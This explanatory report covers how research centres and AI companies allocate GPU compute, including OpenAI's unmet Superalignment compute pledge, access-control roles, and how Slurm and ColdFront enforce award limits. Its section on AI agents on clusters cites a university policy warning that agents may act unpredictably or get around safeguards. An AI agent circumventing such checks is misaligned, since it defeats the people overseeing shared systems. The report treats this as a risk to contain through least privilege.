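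The Kempner rules limit the power of money in two ways. Contributors get no right to jump the queue, because that would take GPUs away from other users. The institute also strongly prefers contributions from money it has given to faculty, such as start-up funds. A new professor who chooses GPUs over another postdoc is therefore mostly deciding how to spend the institute's budget, rather than using a rich lab's own money to buy access.

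The 5% credit takes nothing from other users, because the professor has paid for that part of the new hardware. The arrangement is harder to justify when a member of the institute's associate faculty contributes, because she also moves from the 6% category to the 70% category, where the institute says labs have roughly three times the share. Suppose 20 labs divide the 70% equally and five divide the 6% (invented numbers that give about the right ratio). A lab that moves up goes from 1.2% of the cluster to 3.3%, an average gain of about 11 GPUs, which is more than the 7.2 in the institute's example. The other 20 labs in the top category each lose a little, while the four remaining in the 6% category gain because fewer labs share it. Unless the committee adjusts the percentages, the larger part of her reward could therefore come from colleagues who may have paid just as much.

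### How AI companies divide compute

AI companies face the same problem on a much larger scale. Their GPUs serve customers, train the next model and run experiments that researchers hope will improve the one after that. Company leaders divide the compute among these uses and publish little about how they do it.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives a rare breakdown of its compute spending. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). By Anthropic's estimate, less than a third went to serving customers. These figures are in dollars, so they don't convert directly to GPU-hours, and "research and development" includes both safety research and work on more powerful models.

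Different uses of a company's cluster compete with one another. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that demand for products such as image generation makes it hard for the company to launch new features and invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, can also rent its GPUs to competitors, so an internal project has to be worth more than the rent those GPUs would otherwise earn. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that this business now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Elon Musk has warned his engineers that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI, and that wasting GPUs is a firing offence.

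At least in 2023 and 2024, OpenAI gave its teams compute budgets that it reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could request additional "flex" compute for new projects. This resembles the Kempner Institute's mix of standing shares and special requests, except that at OpenAI executives made the decisions and the rules were private.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed 20% of the compute the company had "secured to date" to this work over four years.

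OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year later, after both leaders resigned. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They all said that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Executives routinely rejected its flex requests, even though its total budget was far below the promised amount. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

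Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

In July 2024, five US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). Altman wrote on X that the commitment was for "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*).

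Altman had a point about which teams were supposed to get the compute. The 2023 announcement called the new Superalignment team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but said that many teams would contribute, and it never promised Superalignment the whole 20%. His description of the purpose is harder to reconcile with the announcement. In 2023 OpenAI said the compute was for aligning superintelligence and described its work on the safety of current products, such as preventing misuse of ChatGPT, as separate and additional, whereas Altman's phrase "safety efforts" could cover both.

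Kahn's reporting is strong evidence that the team OpenAI created for the job didn't get the compute it needed. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the promise as written, because other teams may have used compute on the same problem and the four-year period doesn't end until July 2027.

### How could anyone check such a promise?

The team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or almost nothing for three years and most of it in the fourth.

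The larger uncertainty is which total the percentage applies to. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). If a company starts with 100 units of compute, grows at that rate, and sets aside 20% of the first year's amount every year, the share set aside falls to about 7% of its compute in the second year.

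| Year | Total compute | 20% of first year's compute | As a share of that year's total | 20% of that year's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| 2 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 60 |
| 3 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% | 180 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% | 540 |
| All four | 4,000 | 80 | 2% | 800 |

A reader who missed the words "secured to date" would expect ten times as much compute as OpenAI had promised. On the 5% reading, the total would be 20 units, or 0.5% of everything the company used. Spending and compute don't grow at exactly the same rate, but the gap would be large either way. The senators' letter and Altman's post both left out those words, so by 2024 people were discussing a much bigger promise than the one OpenAI had made.

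To make its promise checkable, the company would have to state the amount in GPU-hours of a named GPU model, with a minimum for each year. It would also have to state whether "secured" compute includes hardware it has ordered but not yet received.

Defining which work counts is harder, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more powerful. They suggest deliberately counting some harmless work as capabilities research rather than letting companies relabel capabilities research as safety. The same bias would suit a safety promise, since a company trying to reach 20% has an incentive to call borderline projects safety.

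Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the GPU-hours, GPU type and kind of work for every workload. The company would regularly publish totals by category, and an independent auditor would verify them. In the paper's hypothetical example, 4% of compute goes to research that doesn't advance capabilities and another 4% to safeguard classifiers, which screen for misuse. From the same log, a company could report 4% for safety under OpenAI's 2023 wording, or 8% under Altman's, which counts both categories.

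Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, that would be accurate enough to check a promise of 20% but not one of 4%.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published a snapshot of how it allocates compute and said it planned to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

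### Should executives set the shares?

The argument for letting executives divide the cluster is that they can see every use at once and respond when conditions change. A successful product launch can use up spare capacity in days, and fixed shares for each team would either leave GPUs idle or keep customers waiting. Team leaders are poor judges of what the whole organization needs, because each has good reasons to want more.

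Extra compute for safety also has to be taken from another use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking it from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait for better AI models. Which option sacrifices less depends on how much customers would gain from those models, and a promise of 20% for safety doesn't address that. The numbers depend heavily on the economic model's assumptions, but someone in the company still has to choose where the compute comes from.

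The Superalignment team's experience is the best argument against letting executives allocate compute at their own discretion. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for the team's compute, and after he left, nobody on the team could. Under that system, a team's compute depends on its standing with a few people. Long-term research is especially vulnerable because its benefits may be years away, while a product needs GPUs this week. Quarterly budgets make this worse, since a team that can't count on its compute beyond three months will hesitate to start an ambitious experiment.

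Executives could keep control of most of the cluster and still guarantee a few long-term teams a minimum number of GPU-hours for at least a year. They would have to give a written reason, which the board could read, for refusing a request below that minimum. They would lose some flexibility in a busy quarter, though these teams could lend out GPUs they weren't using.

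## Who may request, approve and change an allocation?

Somebody has to submit each request, add people to the project, record the decision and set the limit, whether a committee or an executive divides the cluster. Clusters commonly control who can do these things with role-based access control, which gives people roles, such as principal investigator or administrator, and attaches permissions to the roles. According to NIST, the US standards agency, David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised the idea in 1992, and it became an American national standard in 2004.

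### Users, roles and permissions

Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, define a role as a job function that carries some authority and responsibility. A permission allows an operation on an object, such as "change" on "this project's GPU limit". Two mappings connect people to permissions. User assignment (UA) pairs users with roles, and permission assignment (PA) pairs permissions with roles:

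UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES

PA ⊆ PERMISSIONS × ROLES

USERS × ROLES is the set of all possible pairs of a user and a role, and UA contains the pairs that an administrator has chosen. A user may do something if she has at least one role that PA pairs with the permission. For the student who wants to train four language models, the mappings might look like this:

UA = {(supervisor, PI), (student, manager), (officer, approver)}

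PA = {(request time, PI), (request time, manager), (add member, PI), (add member, manager), (approve request, approver)}

The student can request time because she is a manager, and PA pairs that permission with managers. She can't approve the request because PA pairs approval only with approvers. When she graduates, an administrator removes all her permissions by deleting one pair from UA.

Roles also save work. If 40 people each need the same five permissions, granting them directly takes 200 entries. With a role it takes 45, one for each person and one for each permission.

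Two principles guide who should get which role. Least privilege means giving people only the permissions their work requires. If a student who only runs jobs can't add members, someone who steals her password can't use her account to add them. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. In the formal model, an organisation names a set of roles and a number n, and no user may hold n or more roles from the set. The rule ({PI, approver}, 2) therefore prevents anyone from being both a PI and an approver.

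That rule would be too strict for ACCESS, which lets PIs sit on its review committee. The model has a looser version that lets someone hold both roles but not use them in the same login session. This wouldn't help, since a PI could submit a request in the morning, log out, and approve it in the afternoon. Review committees need a rule that applies to each request, so that a PI can judge other people's projects but not her own.

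### Who may do what in four systems

The table compares ACCESS with ColdFront, a web portal for requesting and managing allocations, and with Slurm and Kubernetes, which run the jobs.

| Action | ACCESS | ColdFront | Slurm | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request time | PI, co-PI, allocation manager | PI, manager | Happens elsewhere | Happens elsewhere |
| Add members | PI, co-PI, allocation manager | PI, manager | Coordinator, operator, administrator | Namespace admin |
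| Approve | ACCESS for credits, resource provider for machine time | Centre staff | Happens elsewhere | Happens elsewhere |
| Alter a limit | ACCESS for credits, resource provider for machine time | System administrator | Coordinator (within the parent account's limit), operator, administrator | Cluster administrator |
| Submit jobs | Project members, on the provider's machine | Project members, on the cluster | Users of the account | Namespace editor or admin |
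| Read logs and records | PI and co-PIs (their own requests and reviews), staff | Members (their own projects), director and administrators (all projects) | Operator and administrator (including private data) | Namespace viewer, editor or admin (most objects) |

In ACCESS, a project's principal investigator (PI) should know what her collaborators are doing on the project. Co-PIs and allocation managers can add users and request more time on her behalf. The allocation coordinator, who works for the programme, interprets the rules and processes requests. No member of a project can approve its requests.

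The University at Buffalo's *ColdFront* describes an open-source tool of the same name for computing centres. A principal investigator (PI) creates a project and requests time, and centre staff review the request. Ordinary users can see their projects but can't request anything. A PI can promote a member to manager, and at Buffalo a manager, like the PI, can request and renew allocations and add or remove users.

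Clemson University's *ColdFront Overview* states that students cannot be principal investigators (PIs) or create projects, but a PI can make a student a manager, who then handles members and allocations for the PI. The rule does little to limit what a trusted student can do, but it ensures that a faculty member has agreed to the project and will answer for it. This seems a sensible compromise, since the student often knows better than the supervisor how much computing the work needs. ACCESS gets a similar result by letting graduate students lead small projects with their adviser as co-PI.

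Slurm groups users into accounts that share limits, and an account can contain other accounts. SchedMD's *User Permissions* describes three special roles. An operator can change any user or account in Slurm's database. An administrator can also alter the running scheduler with superuser powers. A coordinator can add users, cancel jobs and change limits in one account and those inside it, but can't raise a limit above the parent account's.

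Penn State's *Managing compute* explains that the owner of each new account automatically becomes its coordinator. A centre that does this must choose carefully where to set the approved limit. Suppose a student's project is capped at 32 GPUs within a department account capped at 128. According to SchedMD's description, a supervisor who coordinates the project's account could raise its cap to 128 without asking anyone. The centre can prevent this by setting the 32-GPU cap on a parent account that the supervisor doesn't coordinate. Penn State also lets someone coordinate an account without permission to run jobs, which suits a lab secretary who only manages the list of members.

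Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, often one for each team. Its permission system closely follows the formal model of role-based access control (RBAC). A "Role" lists permissions within one namespace, and a "RoleBinding" gives them to people, groups or programs. As Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains, someone with the standard "admin" role in a namespace can give colleagues access but can't change the namespace's resource quota. A team leader with this role can therefore choose who shares the team's GPUs but can't give the team more. Kubernetes also makes it hard for people to expand their own access, because without special permission they can't create a role with permissions they lack or give such a role to anyone.

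### Eligibility and the 2025 rules

A person's role determines what they may do on a project, but they must first be eligible to join it. A strong proposal doesn't exempt anyone from the eligibility rules. To lead an ACCESS project, a researcher must be at graduate-student level or above and belong to an eligible organisation in the United States. Colleagues abroad can join, but the PI must contribute substantially to the research, not just lend her name to a foreign researcher.

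ACCESS tightened these rules in autumn 2025, citing a notice that its funder, NSF, had issued in July. ACCESS's *Important update* (2025) required each PI and user to have an email address that matches the institution they list, so Gmail addresses don't qualify. Retired, self-employed and other unaffiliated researchers can no longer lead or join projects. A week later, ACCESS (2025) barred users associated with anything on five government lists. They include those of state sponsors of terrorism, foreign organisations subject to export controls, and companies the Defense Department identifies as Chinese military companies.

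NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025) gives the general reason: to protect NSF-funded research from "malign foreign interference and misappropriation". That concern also applies to computing, since anyone with an account can run their own work on expensive GPUs and may be able to read a project's code and data. A university email address also helps confirm who someone is, and the university usually closes it after they leave.

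But the notice is only loosely linked to the new account rules. It mostly requires training, records and declarations from senior researchers who apply for grants, and from their universities. Its current text doesn't mention computing accounts, email addresses or the five lists, and several of its requirements took effect only in December 2025, after ACCESS had announced its changes.

The rules also create some problems for legitimate researchers. If one user's email address doesn't match her institution, the whole project can't submit any requests. A postdoc who changes university and forgets to update her details can therefore stop her colleagues from getting an extension. ACCESS let unaffiliated PIs keep their existing allocations, but they can no longer exchange their remaining credits for machine time until they find an affiliation. An adjunct post is enough. Users with restricted associations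 lose their accounts.

ACCESS also makes the PI responsible for checking everyone she adds. "Associated with" could mean a current job or a degree from ten years ago, and few PIs are trained to judge which ties count, so a cautious PI may avoid foreign collaborators.

The email check is reasonable and takes little effort. Blocking an entire project over one address is harder to defend, because suspending only that user would protect the machines just as well.

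### Administrators and approvers

Every cluster has administrators who can bypass the approval process. In ColdFront, they can directly change an allocation's status, dates, attributes and members (ColdFront, *What are Allocations?*). A Slurm administrator could raise a project's cap from 32 GPUs to 64 in the scheduler while the portal still shows 32. Even the normal process may depend on one person, since *ColdFront* (Zia, 2018) lists both approving requests and managing the hardware among the system administrator's tasks.

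The usual remedy is to give full powers to very few people. ColdFront's *System Administrators* recommends a limited "staff" status for the others, with extra permissions as they need them. NeSI's *ColdFront roles are defined as groups* describes a New Zealand site where directors can see records and a separate group can approve allocations. NIST's security controls go further and keep people who administer access from also administering audit records, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*. A small centre may struggle to do any of this. If only two people can repair the cluster at night, both need full powers, and neither has much time to check the other's changes.

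Approvers may also stand to gain from their decisions. Conflict-of-interest rules remove them from those decisions, but a panel can only apply the rules to conflicts it knows about. The ACCESS coordinator records known conflicts before assigning reviewers, and reviewers must declare any others. Resource providers also send representatives to support the panel's discussions. ACCESS generally exempts these representatives from the conflict rules unless they are directly involved in a request, even though their employers may prefer some projects to others.

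Two reviewers could also support each other's projects in alternate rounds without judging their own. Ferraiolo and colleagues acknowledge that separation of duties can't prevent collusion, and suggest dividing tasks among people with different skills or interests. That is difficult in a small research field, where most qualified reviewers know one another.

### Permissions that outlast a job

If a principal investigator makes a student a project manager and nobody removes her when she graduates, she keeps a manager's permissions. In Kubernetes, roles can only add permissions, so giving someone a more limited role does not limit their access until the old role is removed.

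Expiry dates and regular reviews are the standard way to end access that people should no longer have. At Buffalo, most allocations last a year, and users lose access if nobody renews the allocation in time. The PI or a manager must also review the project each year and remove anyone who should no longer have access. The centre accepts no new requests or renewals until they submit the review. ACCESS avoids extending most teaching projects so that it can close unused accounts.

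If a student leaves a month after an annual review, she may keep her permissions for another eleven months. Busy PIs can also tick the boxes without looking at the names. Since managers can complete Buffalo's review, a former student who is still listed as a manager and has a working login could approve her own continued access. Linking the portal to the university's staff and student records would identify people who leave the university, but not those who move to another lab within it.

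### Shared logins

Role-based access control depends on each login belonging to one person. If three students share a password, the software gives all of them the same permissions, and a PI can't remove one without locking out the others. Case Western Reserve University's *Acceptable Use Policy for High Performance Computing (HPC) Cluster* bans the practice and makes users responsible for everything done under their accounts.

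A ban on sharing logins is hard to enforce, because two people using one login can look much like one person working long hours. Removing the reason for sharing may work better. NERC, a research cloud in New England, lets PIs and managers give project members access to its resources without waiting for a system administrator. This helps a new student who needs access today, but not a collaborator who fails the eligibility rules. Stricter eligibility rules may even encourage sharing, because a retired scientist who can't have an ACCESS account might be tempted to borrow a colleague's.

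### Service accounts and AI agents

Programs also need permissions. A lab might have a program that starts a test every night, or a website that runs jobs for visitors. In Kubernetes, such a program uses a service account, an identity for software rather than a person. The Kubernetes documentation recommends a separate service account for each application, with only the permissions that application needs. Giving permissions to the namespace's default account is less secure because every program in the namespace that doesn't specify another account can use them.

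Separate accounts take more work to administer, and they don't fully contain the risk. Anyone with the standard "edit" role can run a program under any service account in the namespace. A student with that role can't change her own permissions directly, but she can write a program that changes them through one of those service accounts if that account is allowed to.

AI agents make this problem more urgent because they can write a program, submit it, read the results and submit another without waiting for a person. Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC* reports that some users of its cluster already use agents to monitor Slurm and manage jobs, and the university wants to help those users do so responsibly.

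Other universities differ on how much freedom to give AI agents. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* prohibits agents from submitting or operating jobs independently, but lets them run commands that a user has explicitly reviewed and approved. The university's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* does not count telling an agent how to behave as human oversight, and warns that agents may act unpredictably or get around safeguards. Purdue University's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* allows agents and holds users accountable for whatever an agent does under their accounts.

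Under both approaches, an agent that uses a student's login has all her permissions, and Slurm can't distinguish its jobs from hers. Arizona may therefore discover a breach only after the agent has caused trouble. Purdue's rule makes clear who is to blame but doesn't limit the damage. If the student's agent kept resubmitting a faulty job at her project's cap of 32 GPUs, it would use 1,536 GPU-hours over a two-day weekend, almost a third of her original award.

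A separate account for the agent, with a cap of four GPUs and no permission to add members or request time, would limit that loss to 192 GPU-hours. NIST's standard already requires this kind of least privilege for processes that act on a user's behalf, according to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. Someone still has to own the account and check how the agent uses it. If that person leaves and nobody takes over, the agent can keep submitting jobs until the account expires.

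## How does an approval become a limit that the cluster enforces?

An approval starts as an entry in a web portal, which the scheduler doesn't read. An award of 5,000 GPU-hours has no effect on the cluster until someone copies it into the scheduler's own database. Someone also has to change or remove it there when the award changes or ends. Many universities use the ColdFront portal with the Slurm scheduler, and this combination illustrates each step.

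### From request to active allocation

A PI or manager chooses a cluster in ColdFront, writes a justification and selects the project members who need access. ColdFront then creates an allocation and adds it to the administrators' list of requests. The main statuses it can pass through appear in ColdFront's *Allocation Statuses*:

| Status | Meaning | Effect on Slurm |
|---|---|---|
| New | The PI or manager has submitted a request | None |
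| Approved (optional) | Reviewers have agreed, but an administrator still has to activate it | None |
| Denied | Staff have refused the request and should give a reason | None |
| Active | An administrator has activated it | Members gain access once the Slurm plugin runs |
| Renewal Requested | The PI or manager has asked for another term | None until the old end date |
| Expired or Revoked | The term has ended, or staff have withdrawn access | Members lose access once the plugin runs |

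Northwestern University's *ColdFront Resource Management* says that ordinary allocations will move from "Approved" to "Active" within 24 hours, and users can't submit jobs until then. A group that buys its own node waits longer, because staff must create a Slurm account and then add the node to it. This takes up to ten working days if the node is in stock, and possibly three to six months if it isn't.

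An administrator can activate a request by clicking "Approve", but this sets the end date a year ahead, which would be wrong for the student who has three months to use 5,000 GPU-hours. ColdFront's *Slurm Resource Setup* recommends opening the request first and adding attributes, the settings that ColdFront passes to Slurm. One attribute names the Slurm account, another holds the account's settings, and a third holds the settings for each member. The guide's example sets only a fair share of 100, which doesn't cap usage. The administrator would also have to enter the student's two limits, or her 5,000 GPU-hours would be approved with no cap on what she could use.

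### Copying the decision into Slurm

Even an active allocation exists only in ColdFront's database at first. Three commands connect it to Slurm:

1. `slurm_dump` writes a file that lists the accounts, users and settings of all active allocations.
2. `sacctmgr load` compares this file with Slurm's accounting database and adds whatever is new. It shows the administrator the changes and allows 30 seconds to accept them.
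3. `slurm_check` finds accounts and users in Slurm that no longer have an active allocation in ColdFront, and can remove them.

The second command never removes anything, so a centre that runs only the first two will give new users access without ever revoking anyone's. If a PI takes a former student off the allocation, the student can keep submitting jobs until someone runs `slurm_check`.

Centres can run these commands by hand or on a timer. If a centre runs them every midnight and an administrator revokes a project with 32 GPUs at 9 a.m., the project can hold those GPUs for another 15 hours, or 480 GPU-hours.

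Automatic removal could delete accounts that are still needed. ColdFront's sample output lists an account named "staff", with a user named "hpcadmin", for removal. Administrators may well create such an account directly in Slurm. If they do, ColdFront has no record of it, so the command treats it as a leftover. A preview mode lists the removals without making them, and it would be wise to read that list before scheduling the command.

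### Expiry, renewal and changes

Every ColdFront allocation has an end date, and the portal emails members before it. At Clemson University, reminders go out 30, 14 and 7 days ahead, and PIs and managers can request a renewal during the last 60 days (*Allocations Overview*). When an administrator approves the renewal, the allocation becomes active for another term, 365 days by default, according to ColdFront's *Configuring Allocations*. If staff haven't acted on the request by the end date, the allocation expires. At the University at Buffalo, a PI can't renew an expired allocation and has to request a new one.

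A late renewal can also stop work that is already running. Slurm links each user to an account through a record called an association. According to SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, deleting an association immediately cancels all its running and waiting jobs. If `slurm_check` deletes the associations of an expired project, a training run could end because a renewal request was still waiting for an administrator.

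The *Project and Individual Allocation Annual Review Process* of NERC, a research cloud, warns that projects can still use expired allocations and still have to pay for them. NERC plans to change this, but for now a PI who assumes that an expired allocation has been switched off may be billed for it.

PIs and managers can also request changes in the middle of a term. According to ColdFront's *Allocation Change Requests*, they can ask for a later end date or a new value for any attribute that administrators have marked as changeable. They must justify the change, and the administrator can adjust it before approving it. The new value then has to reach Slurm, just as the original did.

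### Charging units

An administrator may also have to convert an award into the cluster's own currency. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), which belongs to the US Department of Energy, charges for its Kestrel supercomputer in allocation units (AUs). NLR's *System Resource Allocation Units* gives the formula:

AUs = hours × nodes × priority factor × charge factor

The charge factor for a GPU node is 100, and each GPU node has four H100s, so one GPU-hour costs 25 AUs. The priority factor is 1 for normal jobs and 2 for jobs that the user marks as high priority. A job on 16 GPUs for 24 hours needs four nodes:

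24 × 4 × 1 × 100 = 9,600 AUs

At high priority, the same job would use 19,200 AUs. The student's 5,000 GPU-hours would equal 125,000 AUs if she ran everything at normal priority.

For the year from October 2026, NLR's *System Resource Allocation Requests* offers 130 million AUs on Kestrel's GPU nodes:

130,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1,300,000 node-hours

1,300,000 × 4 = 5,200,000 GPU-hours

This is about 95% of what the machine can deliver, which leaves little time for repairs. NLR's *About the Kestrel Cluster* lists 156 GPU nodes, which could supply 1.37 million node-hours if they all ran every hour of the year. High-priority jobs leave more time for repairs because they use up AUs twice as fast, so the same AUs cover fewer node-hours. If everyone chose high priority, the 130 million AUs would cover only 650,000 node-hours, and high priority would give no one an advantage.

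NLR uses AUs so that an award represents roughly the same amount of computing when NLR replaces a machine. It defined one AU as an hour on a node of Peregrine, an older supercomputer. AUs are only a loose measure of speed, however. An hour on a Kestrel GPU node uses ten times as many AUs as an hour on a node with only ordinary processors, but the GPU node's theoretical peak speed is almost 30 times as high. A program that uses GPUs well therefore gets more computing per AU on the GPU node.

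### Where Slurm looks for a limit

Slurm attaches limits to associations. Each association combines a cluster, an account, a user and, optionally, a partition, which is a named group of nodes with its own rules. A researcher who works on two projects has an association for each, and the limits can differ.

Limits can also come from a quality of service (QOS), a class of service that the user selects when submitting a job. According to SchedMD's *Quality of Service (QOS)*, a QOS can change a job's priority, let it preempt other jobs, set limits on it, or multiply its recorded usage. NLR's high-priority option is a QOS. An administrator can also attach a QOS to a partition so that the QOS's limits apply to every job there.

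The same limit may therefore have different values in several places. By default, Slurm looks in this order:

1. The partition's QOS
2. The job's QOS
3. The user's association
4. The project's account, then the accounts above it
5. The whole cluster
6. The partition's own settings

For most limits, Slurm uses the first value it finds, even if a stricter one comes later. In an example from SchedMD, the partition's QOS allows 20 running jobs, while the user's association allows four running jobs and 50 submitted ones. Slurm checks the partition's QOS first, so the user can run 20 jobs and the limit of four does not apply. The user can submit 50 jobs, because only the association sets a limit on submissions.

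Giving a user a looser limit doesn't exempt them from a strict group limit on their account. A partition's maximum running time and maximum number of nodes also normally apply, whatever the other settings allow.

### GPUs held at once and GPU-minutes used over time

The student has a cap of 32 GPUs at once and an award of 5,000 GPU-hours. Slurm enforces these with separate settings, and both cover a whole group's jobs. "TRES" in the settings' names stands for trackable resources, such as GPUs, processors and memory.

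| Setting | Student's value | What it counts | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrpTRES | 32 GPUs | GPUs that the project's running jobs hold now | New jobs wait until others finish |
| GrpTRESMins | 300,000 GPU-minutes | GPU time over the life of the award | No new GPU jobs start, and Slurm may kill running ones |

The second value is 5,000 × 60, because Slurm counts in minutes. If the student's Slurm account is called "smallmodels", an administrator could set both limits with one command:

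`sacctmgr modify account smallmodels set GrpTRES=gres/gpu=32 GrpTRESMins=gres/gpu=300000`

If she asks for 64 GPUs in a single job, Slurm by default accepts the job and leaves it in the queue, even though it can never start under her cap. A QOS with the "DenyOnLimit" flag rejects the job immediately, which is much more helpful to a beginner.

The operators of Discoverer+, a Bulgarian GPU cluster, add another limit. In Discoverer's *SLURM GPU billing*, the example project also has 5,000 GPU-hours, and its limit is the same 300,000 GPU-minutes. But every job also builds up a billing score:

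score per minute = 0.035714 × processor threads + 0.25 × gigabytes of memory + GPUs

Each node has eight GPUs. A job that takes one GPU and an eighth of the node's threads and memory scores about 66 a minute, nearly all of it for memory. A job that takes one GPU and all the threads and memory scores 523 a minute, because nobody else can use the other seven GPUs. The example project has a total score limit of 19.5 million. If each of its jobs took one GPU and a whole node's memory, it would reach that limit after about 620 GPU-hours and lose the rest of its award.

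This is a sensible way to discourage jobs from blocking GPUs they don't use, but the example limit is slightly too low. A project that always took exactly an eighth of a node for each GPU would reach the limit after about 4,911 GPU-hours, 89 short of its award.

### When an award is nearly used up

Suppose a project has a limit of 600,000 GPU-minutes and has used 590,000. A member submits a job for 8 GPUs and 24 hours:

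8 × 24 × 60 = 11,520 GPU-minutes

The project has only 10,000 left. What happens next depends on whether the administrator has turned on the "safe" setting, which SchedMD's *slurm.conf* describes.

With "safe" on, Slurm requires the balance to cover all the time a job requests, as Isambard-AI does, so this job waits. A 20-hour request would need only 9,600 GPU-minutes and could start. A job that would finish in 18 hours still waits if its owner requests 24 as a precaution.

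With "safe" off, Slurm checks only whether the project has already reached its limit. It hasn't, so the job can start. If nothing else changes the project's balance, the job uses up the remaining time after:

10,000 ÷ 8 = 1,250 minutes

Slurm then kills the job after 20 hours and 50 minutes, just over three hours before its requested time is up. If the job hasn't saved a checkpoint, its work is lost and the project has used up its last 10,000 GPU-minutes.

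Other members can lose work too, because Slurm kills all the group's running GPU jobs when the group reaches its limit. If a colleague were already using another 8 GPUs, the balance would last only 625 minutes, and Slurm would then kill both jobs. "Safe" is the better choice for long training runs. Turning it off lets a project use its last few GPU-hours, which may suit groups whose programs save checkpoints often.

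Even with "safe" set, a project can overspend. Suppose the balance is 12,000 GPU-minutes and the member submits the same job under a QOS that charges double. Slurm will charge 23,040 GPU-minutes for the job, but unless the QOS has the "UsageFactorSafe" flag, it compares the balance with the undoubled 11,520. Without the flag, the job starts, runs to the end and leaves the project overdrawn by 11,040 GPU-minutes.

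### Enforcement is off by default

Slurm enforces a stored limit only if an administrator turns enforcement on through the `AccountingStorageEnforce` setting. The "limits" option enforces limits on associations, and "qos" requires every job to use a QOS that its association permits. The "safe" option automatically turns on "limits" but not "qos".

Administrators can easily miss an enforcement setting. On Slurm's mailing list, laddaoui (2025), in *enforce Qos to users*, described a QOS that allowed each user four jobs at a time with one GPU each. Users got around it by naming a different QOS when they submitted jobs. The cluster had "limits" turned on but not "qos". After another administrator suggested adding "qos", laddaoui replied that everything now worked perfectly.

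Some limits have no effect, whatever the enforcement setting. If an administrator sets a GPU-minute limit on the association at the top of a cluster's hierarchy, the limit appears in the list of settings, but Slurm doesn't enforce it, according to the SchedMD support ticket *Bank Account Allocations, and Node-Based Accounting*. GPU-minute limits work only if the cluster ranks jobs with Slurm's "multifactor" method.

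Creating a test project with a limit of a few minutes and trying to exceed it is therefore a better way to check the settings than just looking at them.

### How a fixed award can refill itself

To calculate fair share, Slurm gradually shrinks each project's recorded total of past usage, by half every seven days by default. But Slurm checks GPU-minute limits against the same total, so a project that has used up its award slowly gets it back.

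Gil (2022), in *GrpTRESMins and GrpTRESRaw usage*, reported that a project's recorded processor time at a French national computing centre fell from 15,805 to 15,729 minutes in half an hour, although no jobs were running. If the total kept falling by the same percentage every half hour, it would halve in about three days.

If a project stops computing, its recorded usage after *t* days is:

usage after *t* days = usage now × (1/2)^(*t* / half-life)

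With the default half-life, a student who has used all 300,000 of her GPU-minutes has a recorded total of only 150,000 a week later, so she can use another 2,500 GPU-hours. If she runs a steady number of GPUs instead, her recorded total levels off at the point where new usage balances the decay. For 20 GPUs and a half-life of 10,080 minutes, that point is:

20 × 10,080 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 291,000 GPU-minutes

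This is below her limit, so she could keep about 20 GPUs running indefinitely. Over 90 days, she would use 43,200 GPU-hours, more than eight times her award.

An administrator can turn off decay for the whole cluster and have Slurm reset everyone's usage at fixed intervals. This suits a centre where all awards have the same start and end dates. If the dates differ, a reset on 1 January would refill an award that began in December. Turning off decay also makes fair share cruder, because work from the start of the period counts as much as yesterday's.

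The other solution is to give each project its own QOS, set the GPU-minute limit on that QOS, and add the "NoDecay" flag. Slurm then keeps a permanent total for the QOS, while the account's usage still decays for fair share. An administrator who replied to Gil reported that his centre did this for every project, with few problems.

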